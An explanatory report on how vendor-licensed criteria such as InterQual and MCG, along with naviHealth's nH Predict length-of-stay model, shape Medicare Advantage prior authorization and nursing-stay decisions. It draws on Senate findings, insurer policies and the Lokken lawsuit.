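# Vendor-written decision criteria as the hidden value specification of automated systems

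## What is a vendor-written rubric, and where does it sit in a coverage decision?

Many organisations decide people's cases using criteria that someone else wrote. A health insurer judging whether a patient needs another week of nursing care may compare her file with a licensed guideline or a statistical model's forecast, and another company may have chosen the questions and cut-offs for either one. A *rubric* here means a set of criteria, thresholds or predictions against which someone judges individual cases. The *vendor* is the outside organisation that writes or maintains the rubric. The *deployer*, in this example the insurer, uses it on real cases and is responsible for the decision.

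A rubric is usually also a *value specification*, meaning that it determines in practice which outcomes a system favours and how it trades them off, whether or not anyone calls it that. Setting a patient's expected stay at 14 days rather than 20 involves a trade-off between the risk of sending her home too early and the cost of six more days of care, even if the people who wrote the guideline saw it as purely clinical. American health insurance offers the best-documented cases, because a Senate investigation, federal audits and lawsuits have revealed parts of how these systems work.

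### One request, from the doctor's order to the insurer's letter

Suppose a 78-year-old woman has had surgery for a broken hip, and her hospital doctor orders a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy. Care after a hospital stay is called *post-acute care*. The other main settings for it are inpatient rehabilitation facilities, for patients who need intense therapy, and long-term care hospitals, for the chronically critically ill. The woman belongs to a *Medicare Advantage* plan. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. In Medicare Advantage, its private version, the government pays an insurer a set amount per member, and the insurer must cover at least what traditional Medicare covers.

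Under traditional Medicare, the facility would treat her and send the bill afterwards. Her insurer instead requires *prior authorization*, which means the provider must get approval before giving the care. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF, 95% of Medicare Advantage enrollees are in plans that require it for skilled nursing stays.

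What happens next depends on several layers of documents. Much of what the public knows about the lower layers comes from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. It draws on more than 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. In this example, the patient is a UnitedHealthcare member in 2022, because the report covers that company and period in detail.

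The highest authority is the statute, which requires Medicare to cover care that is "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosing or treating a patient's illness or injury. *Medical necessity*, the standard that care must meet before an insurer has to cover it, comes from that phrase. The phrase leaves almost every practical question open, and Medicare's regulations answer some of them. For skilled nursing, they define what counts as a skilled service and as a need for one, and they require at least three days in an acute hospital first, though Medicare Advantage insurers may waive that requirement. The Medicare Benefit Policy Manual ranks below the regulations and contains day-to-day instructions from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that insurers typically work from the manual's more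 detailed criteria and cite those to patients and doctors.

The plan contract governs different questions, about the terms of the member's coverage. Insurers call the answers "administrative" determinations, and employees without clinical training can make them. At UnitedHealthcare, an internal committee decides which services need prior authorization.

Under rules that took effect in 2024, a Medicare Advantage insurer may apply its own *internal coverage criteria* only where Medicare's are not "fully established". The insurer can write these criteria itself or license vendor content such as InterQual or MCG. The room for vendor criteria varies by setting. Medicare's manual has no admission criteria for long-term care hospitals, so insurers typically use third-party criteria there. The manual has a whole chapter on skilled nursing, so a vendor may affect those requests more through how it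 handles the file than through its criteria.

UnitedHealthcare moved this work in 2021 to naviHealth, a contractor that manages post-acute care. A January 2022 presentation describes a naviHealth coordinator running nH Predict, the company's length-of-stay model, while the patient is still in hospital, to find the "optimal" placement. UnitedHealthcare told the Subcommittee that the presentation is wrong if it suggests the algorithm decided admissions. The hospital enters the patient's details in naviHealth's online portal or gives them by phone. The portal works as a checklist, so its settings affect which facts reach a reviewer. A naviHealth work instruction from April 2022 set out the questions for phone coordinators and included a warning in every section not to guide providers or supply answers. The instruction's stated goal was to get the appropriate patients to the appropriate level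 of care in good time.

According to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a health care professional must review any Medicare Advantage denial based on medical necessity, and the insurer may not base the decision on software that ignores individual circumstances. A decision to deny, cut or end coverage on those grounds is called an *adverse determination*. The letter announcing it is also written from a template. Humana revised its templates in the fall of 2019, and one of its lead medical directors described changes to two post-acute templates as "important for denial purposes" because they would help the company "to uphold a denial on appeal".

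After approval, once the patient is in the facility, the insurer can still check whether coverage should continue. This is called *continued stay review*, though KFF calls it concurrent review. Prior authorization, continued stay review and review after the fact together make up *utilization management*.

A patient can appeal a denial at five levels. She first asks the insurer to reconsider. If the insurer upholds its denial or misses the deadline, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer that CMS hires. She can then appeal to the Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals, the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a federal judge. The *overturn rate* is the share of appealed denials that are reversed. Few patients appeal, so it doesn't measure the share of all denials that were wrong.

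The rules become more exact and less public from the statute down to the work instruction. Anyone can read the statute, the regulations and the manual. Vendors license their criteria to customers, and the work instruction and the emails about templates became public because a Senate panel obtained them. A letter can therefore cite the manual accurately without showing the patient the text that did most to decide the case.

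### Three kinds of rubric

The rubrics in that stack work in different ways. A *written guideline* lists conditions in words. It resembles what CMS means by an algorithm in prior authorization. *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), from MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on public insurance for people with low incomes, describes that kind of algorithm as a flow chart of if-then statements. For example, if a patient has a certain diagnosis, she should be able to get a certain test. A doctor can read a written guideline line by line and dispute any part of it.

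A *predictive model used as a yardstick* has no written criteria to dispute. It uses past patients' records to forecast, say, how many days a new patient will spend in a facility, and a reviewer then compares the actual stay with the forecast. The forecast becomes a rubric only when someone treats the predicted day as the day by which the patient ought to leave. The standard then reflects whatever shaped past stays, including refusals to pay. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) warn of this problem in tools trained on insurers' earlier decisions, where old denials become evidence of what was appropriate.

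A *review threshold* determines which cases people review but leaves the verdict to them. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests for medical procedures into those it could have "auto approved" and those it "force pended", or set aside for the clinical review team. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations lists three of the model's weights, none of which measures the patient's need: the service's current denial rate, the potential for fraud and waste, and the reviewer labour costs that an automatic approval would save.

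Insurers consistently say that tools of this sort can only approve, and that physicians make every final denial on medical grounds. That is a real safeguard, but committee minutes on the UnitedHealthcare trial recorded "an increase in adverse determination rate", which the company attributed to evidence that the original review had missed. The explanation may well be right, since closer review sometimes finds sound reasons to refuse. Whoever sets the threshold therefore helps determine the number of denials, even though the software issues none.

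### When the insurer's parent owns the vendor

naviHealth is an awkward example of an outsider. Optum, a sister company of UnitedHealthcare under the same parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought it in May 2020. When UnitedHealthcare uses naviHealth, then, both sides answer to one owner, and their record cannot show how a vendor with no stake in the insurer's costs would behave.

The case is still useful because naviHealth also works for its owner's competitors. Humana has had a contract with it since 2017. The federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* and found that naviHealth had processed half of all their requests for skilled nursing admission in June 2024. For its owner's competitors, naviHealth is fully an outside author, and it belongs to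 a rival. Common ownership doesn't solve the problem of supervision either. HHS OIG questioned whether insurers give their contractors appropriate training and oversight, and an insurer can neglect to supervise a sister company as easily as an unrelated contractor.

### How review left the hospital

The first chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *Controlling Costs and Changing Patient Care?* (1989) opens with a patient who calls an 800 number before gallbladder surgery to notify the organisation that does utilization management for her employer. Twenty years earlier, she would probably not have had such a number to call.

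Hospitals used to review their own use of care. Some set up committees to do this during the Second World War because beds were short. When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it required hospitals to run utilization review committees and forbade federal "supervision or control over the practice of medicine". Costs then rose far more than predicted, and policymakers came to see the committees as a formality. In 1972 Congress provided for physician-controlled review organisations in each community, but most of them delegated the work back to the hospitals, and in 1982 Congress replaced them with statewide bodies. Employers paid medical bills with few questions until the economic shocks of the 1970s led them to examine what they were paying for.

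Advance approval was still unusual in 1983, when only 14% of employee health plans required it for hospital admission, according to surveys cited by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. As it spread later in the decade, reviewers of expensive cases mostly negotiated with doctors, and estimates put outright refusals at 1 to 2%.

The Institute of Medicine attributes much of the shift to third-party review in the 1980s to research. Studies of small areas had found two- to fourfold differences in how often doctors used the same procedure, and other work suggested that a quarter to a third of medical services might bring patients little or no benefit. Purchasers also learned to present cost control as a matter of quality. But to decide which upcoming admissions to question, reviewers needed uniformly coded diagnoses, a large body of comparable cases, and software to search it.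 All of these improved over the 1970s and 1980s, along with explicit criteria for judging appropriateness, and it became feasible to review individual cases on a large scale. Specialist firms could then sell this service to insurers and employers that did not want to build it themselves.

The criteria included value choices from the start. Reviewers of continued stays often judged them against the average length of stay in the western United States, where stays were shorter than in other regions. The data did not require them to use the western average instead of the national one, and choosing it built a preference for shorter stays into what looked like a plain statistic. The Institute of Medicine acknowledged that research can clarify but not fully resolve questions such as whether cataract surgery for a small loss of vision is an appropriate use of limited resources.

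### The scale today

Medicare Advantage insurers alone made nearly 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024 (KFF, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*), up from 49.8 million in 2023 (AHA, *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024*, 2026, a hospital association's summary of the KFF analysis). The total covers every kind of service and doesn't show how many decisions were based on a vendor's rubric.

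Newer data cannot update it because the rule requires insurers to publish percentages and response times but leaves counts optional. Insurers had to publish their 2025 figures by the end of March 2026, and KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gathers them for the largest companies. The median Medicare Advantage response took about a day for a standard request and under ten hours for an urgent one, against legal limits of 14 days and 72 hours. KFF thinks growing use of AI and electronic systems probably explains part of that speed. Traditional Medicare has rarely used prior authorization, but CMS has contracted with AI companies to pilot it for selected services in six states.

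The main source on how many insurers use AI is a survey that sixteen states sent to large health insurers in October 2024. Mello and colleagues report from it that 37% used AI for prior authorization, 44% for claims and 56% for utilization management. Those figures look too high for actual use, because the counts in *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a staff report from the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, match them only if one includes firms that expected to start within a year. Humphreys (2025), the Pennsylvania commissioner who chaired the survey group, gives a third set of percentages in the memo *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*. They are consistent with counting only the firms that use AI in the given area or plan to.

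| Area | In production, of 93 firms (NAIC) | Due within a year (NAIC) | Share in Mello and colleagues | Share in Humphreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 18 (19%) | 16 | 37% | 29% |
| Claims | 31 (33%) | 10 | 44% | 62% |
| Utilization management | 42 (45%) | 10 | 56% | 70% |

The survey covered individual, employer and student plans, not Medicare Advantage. Its definition of AI includes fairly simple regression models but excludes scorecards that map a person's characteristics to a decision by fixed rules, so a vendor's written guideline running as if-then software might not count. Among the 76 firms selling individual coverage, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for approval, compared with nine for denial. Only four of those nine had it in production.

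Of the 78 firms that already used AI somewhere in their business, NAIC found that 65 had relied on a third party for components, joint development or the whole system. Eight had developed their AI entirely in-house, and five fit none of these categories.

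## How do InterQual and MCG turn medical judgement into rules?

InterQual and MCG are the two best-known written guidelines in American utilization management. InterQual belongs to Optum, UnitedHealthcare's sister company, though many of its documents carry the name of Change Healthcare, the Optum business that publishes it. MCG grew out of the Seattle consulting firm Milliman & Robertson and now belongs to the media company Hearst. Hospitals as well as insurers license both products, so a hospital can check a case against the criteria before sending the insurer a request.

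Both vendors advertise large customer numbers. Johnson and Finn (2024), in *InterQual Overview for National Association of Insurance Commissioners*, a presentation for Optum, counted more than 4,300 hospitals and more than 300 payers and government entities as customers. MCG Health's *30th Edition of MCG Care Guidelines Reflects Advances in Evidence-Based Medicine* (2026) claims a majority of payers and over 3,200 hospitals. These figures are not market shares, because one organisation can license both products and a huge insurer counts the same as a tiny one.

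### Working through a review

Suppose a nurse is using InterQual to review the request for the 78-year-old with the broken hip. Change Healthcare's *InterQual Conducting a Level of Care Review* (2023) describes the steps. She first searches by keyword or diagnosis code for a *subset*, the group of criteria for one condition or type of care, and picks an edition if her organisation holds several. For skilled nursing she then selects a stage, such as preadmission, admission, week 1, continued stay or discharge. The software opens a decision tree, and she expands its branches and selects the criteria points that the patient's record supports. Many points have notes giving the reasoning or literature behind them, and she must read the notes in red.

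For acute hospital care, the reviewer selects an *episode day* (a numbered day of the stay), and each day can have its own criteria. A patient whose condition has not changed may therefore qualify on Monday but not on Tuesday, if Tuesday's criteria are stricter.

The paper *Determining level of care appropriateness in the patient journey from acute care* describes an older version of InterQual, from when McKesson owned it. To be admitted, a patient had to meet criteria for both severity of illness (how sick she was) and intensity of service (how much treatment she was getting). To stay, she had to meet only the intensity of service criteria, so a patient who was still quite ill could fail if she was getting less treatment. A Michigan insurer's 2025 rules still refer to "intensity of service" criteria for continued stays in rehabilitation.

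A day in hospital can fail the criteria without being a mistake. At US veterans' hospitals, trained nurses apply InterQual to continued stays and are expected to review at least 80% of inpatient days. *Do discharge delays explain longer stays at veterans health administration hospitals?* used these reviews but counted a day as avoidable only if the patient failed the criteria and could have received the care somewhere less intensive.

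The criteria are short. One line in InterQual's adult hospital criteria, "Oxygen ≥ 40%", helps identify patients who need intermediate care, a level between an ordinary ward and critical care. AmeriHealth Administrators' *2025 InterQual guidelines*, a summary of that year's changes, explains that the vendor removed an endpoint from the line so that it would include patients who still need that much oxygen.

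MCG organises its guidelines mainly by diagnosis or procedure. According to a guide from the clinical software company EvidenceCare, guidelines for an identified condition such as pneumonia cover 70 to 80% of cases. A reviewer uses a "general recovery" guideline when the diagnosis is unclear or the case is complex, and a "multiple condition" guideline when a second active illness could prolong the stay. Choosing a guideline takes judgement, even before its criteria are applied. A patient who is short of breath might have pneumonia, heart failure or both, and the answer affects which admission criteria she has to meet.

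### Where the criteria come from

Optum's *5 step InterQual evidence-based development process* lists research, critical appraisal, writing, peer review, and a final quality check before release. Staff doctors and nurses do most of the work, and outside clinicians comment on drafts. Optum's *InterQual Criteria* puts the pool of reviewers at more than 1,200 and describes the appraisal as using "elements of the GRADE approach", which is a weaker claim than following GRADE. GRADE is a widely used method that rates the certainty of a body of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation, which also depends on harms, costs and patients' values.

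MCG's editors do something similar. Milliman's *Evidence-based guidelines* says they review and rank more than 174,000 references a year and cite over 47,000. Johnson and Finn report that InterQual cites more than 53,000 articles and that half its subsets need literature updates each year. These numbers show that both vendors search widely, but not how many criteria rest on a trial and how many on a panel's opinion. Change Healthcare's *InterQual Coordinated Care Proprietary Notice (Software)*, the licence text for one InterQual product, describes the content as a synthesis of evidence-based standards, current practice and consensus among clinicians.

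*Creating objective frailty criteria* (Udani, 2025) gives an unusually full account of how these ingredients are combined. Udani, a senior medical director at InterQual, and his team wanted reviewers to be able to count *frailty* as a risk factor in hospital admissions. Frailty is a state in which age, illness and impairment leave a patient vulnerable to setbacks. The team reviewed more than 65 articles and cited 31. They found evidence that frailty matters. For example, frail patients who arrive with worsening heart failure die in hospital more often and stay longer. The research was much less helpful for deciding who counts as frail, and the team found no gold standard among the more than 60 assessment tools they examined.

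So the team took the features that widely used tools shared and focused on those a reviewer could easily find in a hospital record. Outside doctors then added and removed items, partly to make the criteria "defensible from both payer and provider perspectives", and 15 panels of customers tested them on cases. This seems like a sensible way to write a usable rule, and Udani expects it to help complex cases win approval. But it also means a patient may not count as frail if nobody wrote down her weight loss or exhaustion. Udani describes consulting payers, providers and doctors, but doesn't mention consulting patients.

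A new edition can also change the number of days in the criteria. AmeriHealth Administrators, which runs health plans for employers, reports that the 2025 edition extended the criteria for adult bowel obstruction and pancreatitis from four episode days to five, and for childhood cellulitis from three to four. Each change was based on benchmark data on the *geometric mean length of stay* (GMLOS). The geometric mean of three stays is the cube root of their product. For stays of 3, 4 and 18 days it is 6 days, while the ordinary average is 8.3, because unusually long stays affect the geometric mean less. It is a reasonable summary of what hospitals typically do, but it doesn't show what they should do. The same was true of the western American averages that reviewers used in the 1980s. ICD10monitor's *Don't Use GMLOS to Reduce Readmissions and Short-Stay Audit Confusion* makes this objection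 to hospitals that treat the figure as the right length of stay, and argues that a stay is the right length when the patient medically needs every day of it.

Insurers also adopt editions at different times. Priority Health, a Michigan insurer, moved to the 2026 criteria on July 13, 2026, and Blue Cross Blue Shield of North Dakota began using them for care from August 1. For almost three weeks, the two insurers could assess identical patients under different editions of the same product.

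### MCG's goal lengths of stay

MCG's guidelines also give a *goal length of stay*, the number of days a patient should need if recovery goes well. People have argued over what this number means since at least 2000. In *The Milliman-Robertson Length of Stay Debate*, a letter to *Pediatrics*, Sparks (2000) explained that the disputed publication had always called its figures goals, never averages or maximums. They were meant to be ambitious and to apply only to uncomplicated patients. Many contributors thought of them as something like par in golf, which most players don't achieve.

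Other evidence from the period fits that description. Relias Media's *Even the best can't compete with M&R* reports a comparison of the goals with average stays at the 100 top hospitals in a study by the data company HCIA-Sachs. Of 36 children's conditions, only one, an infection in newborns, had a goal longer than the hospitals' average stay. If an insurer had treated the goals as limits, the average stay at these hospitals would have reached or passed the limit for the other 35. This doesn't show that the goals were unsafe, because the hospitals' averages include children with complications and the goals left them out.

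Thomas Cleary, who headed pediatric infectious diseases at the University of Texas-Houston Medical School, sued Milliman & Robertson over the guidelines and alleged that "kids might die" because of them, according to California Healthline's *PEDIATRICS*. Both sides could have been right about the facts, because a goal that is harmless as an aspiration can be dangerous when an insurer uses it as a cut-off, and the publisher does not control how insurers use it.

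Insurers can also change the length-of-stay goal. *Customizations to Care Guidelines 26th Edition* (2022), from the insurer Amerigroup, records that it revised MCG's goal for a lumpectomy, the removal of part of a breast, to two days after surgery. Amerigroup added that federal or state mandates override the guideline's figure where they apply.

### An invented admission rule

The vendors restrict copying of their skilled nursing criteria, so the rule below is invented. It has the same general structure as public rules such as Iowa Medicaid's *Skilled Level of Care* (2012), which allows a stay to be approved only if the patient meets every condition on a list.

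Meets criteria = S AND (N ≥ 2 OR (D < 50 AND T ≥ 5)) AND H < 8

- S is true if the patient has been medically stable for 24 hours.
- N is the number of intravenous doses she needs per day.
- D is the distance in metres she can walk without hands-on help.
- T is the number of days per week on which she needs therapy.
- H is the number of hours per day that someone can help her at home.

A stable patient qualifies if she would be alone at home for most of the day and needs either regular intravenous treatment or near-daily therapy for poor walking. Suppose two women are recovering from the same operation.

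| | Mrs Allen | Mrs Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Stable for 24 hours (S) | Yes | Yes |
| Intravenous doses per day (N) | 0 | 0 |
| Walking distance (D) | 48 m | 52 m |
| Therapy days per week (T) | 5 | 5 |
| Hours of help at home (H) | 4 | 4 |
| Result | Meets criteria | Does not meet criteria |

A nurse can approve Mrs Allen at once. Mrs Brown's request goes to a physician, who may approve or deny it.

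Suppose good studies show that going home instead of to a facility raises a patient's chance of a serious fall in the next month by 0.10 − 0.001 × D. The extra risk is then 5.2 percentage points for Mrs Allen and 4.8 for Mrs Brown. The risk falls steadily as D increases, with no sudden change at 50 metres, so the studies can inform the rule but can't determine its cutoff.

Setting the cut-off means putting a dollar value on avoiding a serious fall. If that value is L and a stay costs $7,000, the stay is worthwhile when the extra risk multiplied by L is more than $7,000. A cut-off at 50 metres, where the extra risk is 5 points, implies that L is $140,000. At that value, the stay is worth $280 more than it costs for Mrs Allen and $280 less for Mrs Brown. If the author thinks that avoiding a fall is worth $280,000, the cut-off moves to 75 metres and both women qualify. An author who picks 50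 metres because it is a round number also puts a dollar value on avoiding a fall, probably without noticing.

The calculation also counts only one kind of harm. It leaves out Mrs Brown's fear of falling and the strain on the daughter who provides those four hours of help, which both favour a higher cut-off. It also leaves out the infections Mrs Brown might catch in a facility and her wish to be at home, which favour a lower one. Studies of falls can't settle which of these the calculation should include.

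The rule also sets the burden of proof. Two walks by the same patient on the same day might easily differ by five metres, so Mrs Brown's 52 could have been 48. The rule as written resolves that doubt in the insurer's favour. A rule that held back only patients who managed 55 metres or more would resolve it in hers, but the insurer would then pay for some stays that patients did not need.

Missing data raises a similar problem. Suppose the therapist forgot to record Mrs Brown's distance. If she needed two intravenous doses a day, the omission wouldn't matter, because the doses alone would satisfy the middle condition. If she had no intravenous treatment, the formula would give no result, and somebody would have to decide how to treat the blank. Counting it as "not met" penalises the patient for the therapist's lapse, while telling the nurse to phone the ward puts the burden on the insurer.

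Insurers make these choices explicitly. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan's *Blue Cross and BCN Local Rules for 2025 for post-acute care* (2025) requires a medical director to review a request for a skilled nursing stay based only on complex nursing needs if the paperwork doesn't explain why a lower level of care would be unsafe, for instance because nobody at home can help. This puts the burden of justifying the stay on the provider. After a major joint replacement, the insurer also refuses therapy notes from the day of surgery or the day after. Blue Cross Blue Shield of North Dakota's *2026 InterQual Criteria Implementation* is more lenient about missing data. It lets the insurer's nurses use clinical information from the day of a skilled nursing admission and up to three days before.

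A rule's author can also make a cut-off less rigid. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Nebraska's *Medicare Advantage Medical Policy Updates* includes the insurer's own criteria for repairing an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery. Subject to other conditions, a woman qualifies for open surgery at a diameter of 5 cm and a man at 5.5 cm. A smaller aneurysm can still qualify if the patient is unusually short and makes the decision jointly with the doctor. This is an improvement for small patients, but it adds another cut-off, because a woman counts as short only if she is 60.5 inches or less.

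### Licences and local changes

A doctor may have trouble finding out which rule an insurer applied. Change Healthcare's licence notice describes the content as confidential and a trade secret, and people given access to evaluate it must promise not to disclose it. Outsiders can see some criteria through web portals. Hoag, a Californian health care provider, says visitors to its MCG portal must accept terms, give a name and enter a verification code. They can then read the guidelines in a browser but can't copy or print them.

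Even a doctor with access to the standard criteria may get the wrong answer from them, because insurers edit what they license. Priority Health's *We'll use 2026 InterQual criteria starting July 13* says that decisions in 14 categories, including skilled nursing, will use "modifications to 2026 InterQual criteria" for all plan types. In these categories, the rule for a Priority Health patient therefore combines Optum's text with the insurer's changes.

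The Michigan document shows how much such changes can matter. It sets its own minimums for items that a reviewer can select in InterQual, such as "IV or IM medication management". The patient must need the medication at least twice a day or be on at least two such medications, and must need airway suctioning at least four times in 24 hours. The document also makes trouble moving around, such as walking or getting out of a chair, a required criterion for therapy in a skilled nursing facility. If a patient's only recorded decline is in eating or using the toilet, a medical director has to review the request, and the document adds that she can get therapy for this at home or as an outpatient.

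The Michigan rules formally determine only which cases a medical director sees, but in practice they also contain conclusions about those cases. For example, if a patient now needs no more than a helper's steadying hand for most activities, this counts as a sign that she has got all she can from rehabilitation in that setting and that "discharge is expected". A medical director who disagrees would have to go against the insurer's written view.

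Local changes can help patients too. North Dakota's nurses may approve an urgent home health evaluation after a hospital stay without using InterQual, based on a conversation about the patient's needs. Insurers also edit the criteria for administrative reasons. Amerigroup's *Customizations to Care Guidelines 28th Edition* (2024) says that most of its changes bring MCG into line with the company's existing medical policies, and an internal committee reviews them. Optum offers to build an insurer's own policies into the InterQual software, so a nurse may work through the vendor's criteria and her employer's in the same program.

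Some of these edits, such as Michigan's, are public, but others are harder to see. Anthem's *Medical Policies* says that the standard MCG guidelines and Anthem's customized versions are both proprietary. It also says local plans can choose whether to implement a guideline Anthem wrote itself, so two plans in the same corporate group may apply different rules.

An insurer can also switch vendors. On June 1, 2026, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Nebraska replaced InterQual with MCG for its Medicare Advantage members but kept InterQual for its commercial members. Two of its members with the same surgeon and the same X-ray findings may now have to meet different vendors' criteria.

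Insurers differ even on which services need approval. AJMC's *Commercial Insurer Prior Authorization Rules Remain Highly Fragmented* (2026) summarises a research letter in which Zaari Jabri and colleagues compared the public manuals of Aetna, Humana and UnitedHealthcare. At least one of the three required prior authorization for 4,645 billing codes, but all three required it for only 638 (14%). For 66% of the codes, only one insurer did. Approval requirements also differed. Aetna required a review of where the care would take place for more than 200 services, compared with 33 at UnitedHealthcare and 11 at Humana.

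The researchers used ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, an old language model, to read the manuals, and checked by hand the number of codes it found. They left out outside utilization management companies, so the true differences could be larger or smaller. Still, the medical evidence is the same for all three companies, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that their rules simply follow from it.

### What the software adds

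Both vendors now sell software that does part of the reviewer's work. InterQual AutoReview, which Optum recommends for hospitals and health systems, fills in the review with clinical data from the patient's electronic record. Optum's *InterQual 2026 marks 50 years of clinical rigor, advancing automated, evidence-based care* (2026) says that AutoReview now supports 98% of condition-specific reviews on day one and 58% of continued-stay reviews.

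"Supports" is vague here. HIT Consultant (2019) reported that AutoReview could provide a full admission review for more than 50 common conditions, and that on average it could fill in 75% of the data for an initial review. A review could evidently count as automated even if a person still supplied a quarter of the data. The 2026 figure therefore probably means that AutoReview can do some or all of the data entry for 98% of the reviews in that category.

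The 98% figure doesn't mean that the software completes 98% of reviews without a person or that 98% of its entries are correct, let alone that 98% of patients get approval. It also covers only condition-specific reviews on the first day, so it excludes patients who fit no particular condition. Continued stays may be harder because they depend more on a patient's progress, which staff often record in free text, but Optum gives no reason for the lower figure.

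Auth Accelerator, a newer Optum product for prior authorization, uses AI to compare the documents a provider submits with the relevant InterQual criteria. Optum says that the clinical experts who write the criteria also develop and refine the model, and that care decisions stay "firmly in human hands".

According to MCG's *Artificial Intelligence Methodology*, staff first restructure the guidelines so that a language model can navigate them. The model then works through a guideline using specific questions about the patient's record, because models can miss things when given too much information at once. To test the system, MCG's physician editors and informatics staff review real, anonymised cases against the guidelines. MCG treats their answers as correct, compares the model's answers with them and analyses the errors.

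This procedure tests *fidelity*, whether the software applies the rubric as written, but it can't test *validity*, whether the rubric measures what it should, such as a patient's need for care. If following a guideline means the wrong patients are sent home, a model that matches the judgments of MCG's editors perfectly will reproduce that error.

When MCG's editors disagree with each other, MCG settles the matter through a structured review and writes down "conventions" for that guideline, which become instructions for the model. Suppose a guideline says "unable to walk safely" and two editors differ over a patient who can walk with a frame. Whatever they decide becomes a rule for every later patient with a frame. This probably makes decisions more consistent, and it is better than leaving the model to guess. But the conventions add criteria that a doctor who reads only the guideline won't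 know about.

MCG Health estimates that CareWebQI Synapse, its version for insurers, cuts the time for a medical necessity review by 70 to 80%. The estimate does not measure whether the reviews are correct.

### A screening tool or a rule?

The vendors have a serious case for shared criteria, because without them a patient's care depends heavily on where she is treated. Johnson and Finn's examples include newborns with opioid withdrawal, whose hospital stays varied between sites from 2 to 28 days. The babies' needs are unlikely to have differed that much. No doctor can keep up with tens of thousands of articles, and a written criterion at least gives the hospital and the insurer something specific to argue about. If software also finds the relevant facts in minutes, patients who clearly qualify get an answer sooner.

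Critics mostly accept that doctors need guidance, but they object that guidance meant for sorting cases becomes a rule for deciding them, as Cleary alleged of the goal lengths of stay. The vendors reply that this would be a misuse. Change Healthcare says in its licence notice that the content is only for "screening guidelines", not for final clinical or payment determinations, and that it can't be the sole basis for a definitive decision. Insurers sometimes go further. McLaren Health Plan's *Medical Necessity and Clinical Criteria* states that clinical criteria "are not used to deny care".

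That last claim is true only in a narrow sense. At Blue Cross Blue Shield of North Dakota, for example, a physician decides every case that fails the nurse's screen. But the criteria, like the sorting model that UnitedHealthcare tested in 2021, help determine which patients' cases reach someone who can deny them. The vendors' reply is also hard to reconcile with another Optum product, Decision Reasons, a library of plain-language text explaining to patients why a service "may not be clinically appropriate". Clearer letters are good for patients, but by selling wording for denials, Optum shows it knows that its criteria play a part in them.

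Conifer Health's *Clinical Guidelines* defends the use of MCG by saying that its benefits are highly likely to outweigh any harms from delayed or reduced access, because the criteria are unlikely to lead to inappropriate denials. This assumes the point in dispute, since judging whether a denial was inappropriate requires a standard other than the criteria that produced it.

North Dakota's policy does give the physician such a standard. The physician may consider the patient's records, scientific evidence, professional standards and expert opinion, and the policy doesn't make the InterQual result binding. Whether the result is binding in practice depends on how often physicians approve patients who failed the screen. InterQual is working as a screening tool if they approve many, but if they approve almost none, the 50-metre line is the rule for Mrs Brown, regardless of the licence's terms.

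## How did a length-of-stay prediction end up in court?

Unlike InterQual and MCG, naviHealth's length-of-stay model, nH Predict, has no written criteria that a doctor can point to and dispute. In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth, alleging that the company let the model's forecasts decide when coverage of nursing facility stays ended. Other patients and estates joined the suit in April 2024. UnitedHealth denies the allegation, and the court has not yet decided whether it is true.

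The filings in that case, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, give the fullest public account of how naviHealth uses the model. They mix sworn statements, lawyers' arguments and untested allegations, which deserve different amounts of trust.

### What the model predicts

Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, described nH Predict under penalty of perjury in February 2026. Her declaration accompanies UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). She lists six things that the model estimates or reports for a patient in a skilled nursing facility:

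- how much function the patient may regain there
- how long she will stay
- how intensive her therapy will be
- how much help she will need from caregivers afterwards
- how likely she is to go back to an acute hospital
- where similar patients went when they left

The forecasts are based on the past experience of "similarly situated" members. According to Druga, the data come only from stays in skilled nursing facilities, and naviHealth doesn't use the model for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term care hospitals.

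She doesn't list the inputs or explain what makes two members similar. Age, diagnosis, walking ability and living alone would all be sensible inputs, but a patient reading the declaration couldn't tell whether the model used the fact that mattered most in their own case. The plaintiffs' lawyers may know more than the public, because the company's lawyers wrote that they had already handed over documents explaining the inputs.

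Optum has also pointed out that naviHealth "is not generative AI", according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. That is a fair correction to anyone picturing a chatbot, but it doesn't affect the dispute. Staff who treat a prediction as a limit can cut off a patient's care whether the prediction comes from a simple average or a sophisticated model.

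### How a forecast becomes a review date

Suppose the 78-year-old woman with the broken hip gets her approval and moves into a skilled nursing facility. A naviHealth *care coordinator*, usually a nurse or therapist, follows her case, and nH Predict forecasts a stay of 18 days.

The coordinator can use this number to plan. If the woman will need home care, safety equipment or somewhere else to live, the coordinator can start arranging it on day 4 instead of day 17. A good forecast could spare her a week of waiting in a facility after she is well enough to leave. Even a critic of the insurer should want someone to do this planning.

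The coordinator can also use the forecast to help choose a date for the woman's continued stay review. By that date the coordinator collects the facility's records and either authorises more days or refers the case to a *medical director*, a naviHealth physician. Druga swore that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgment and may approve care but not deny it.

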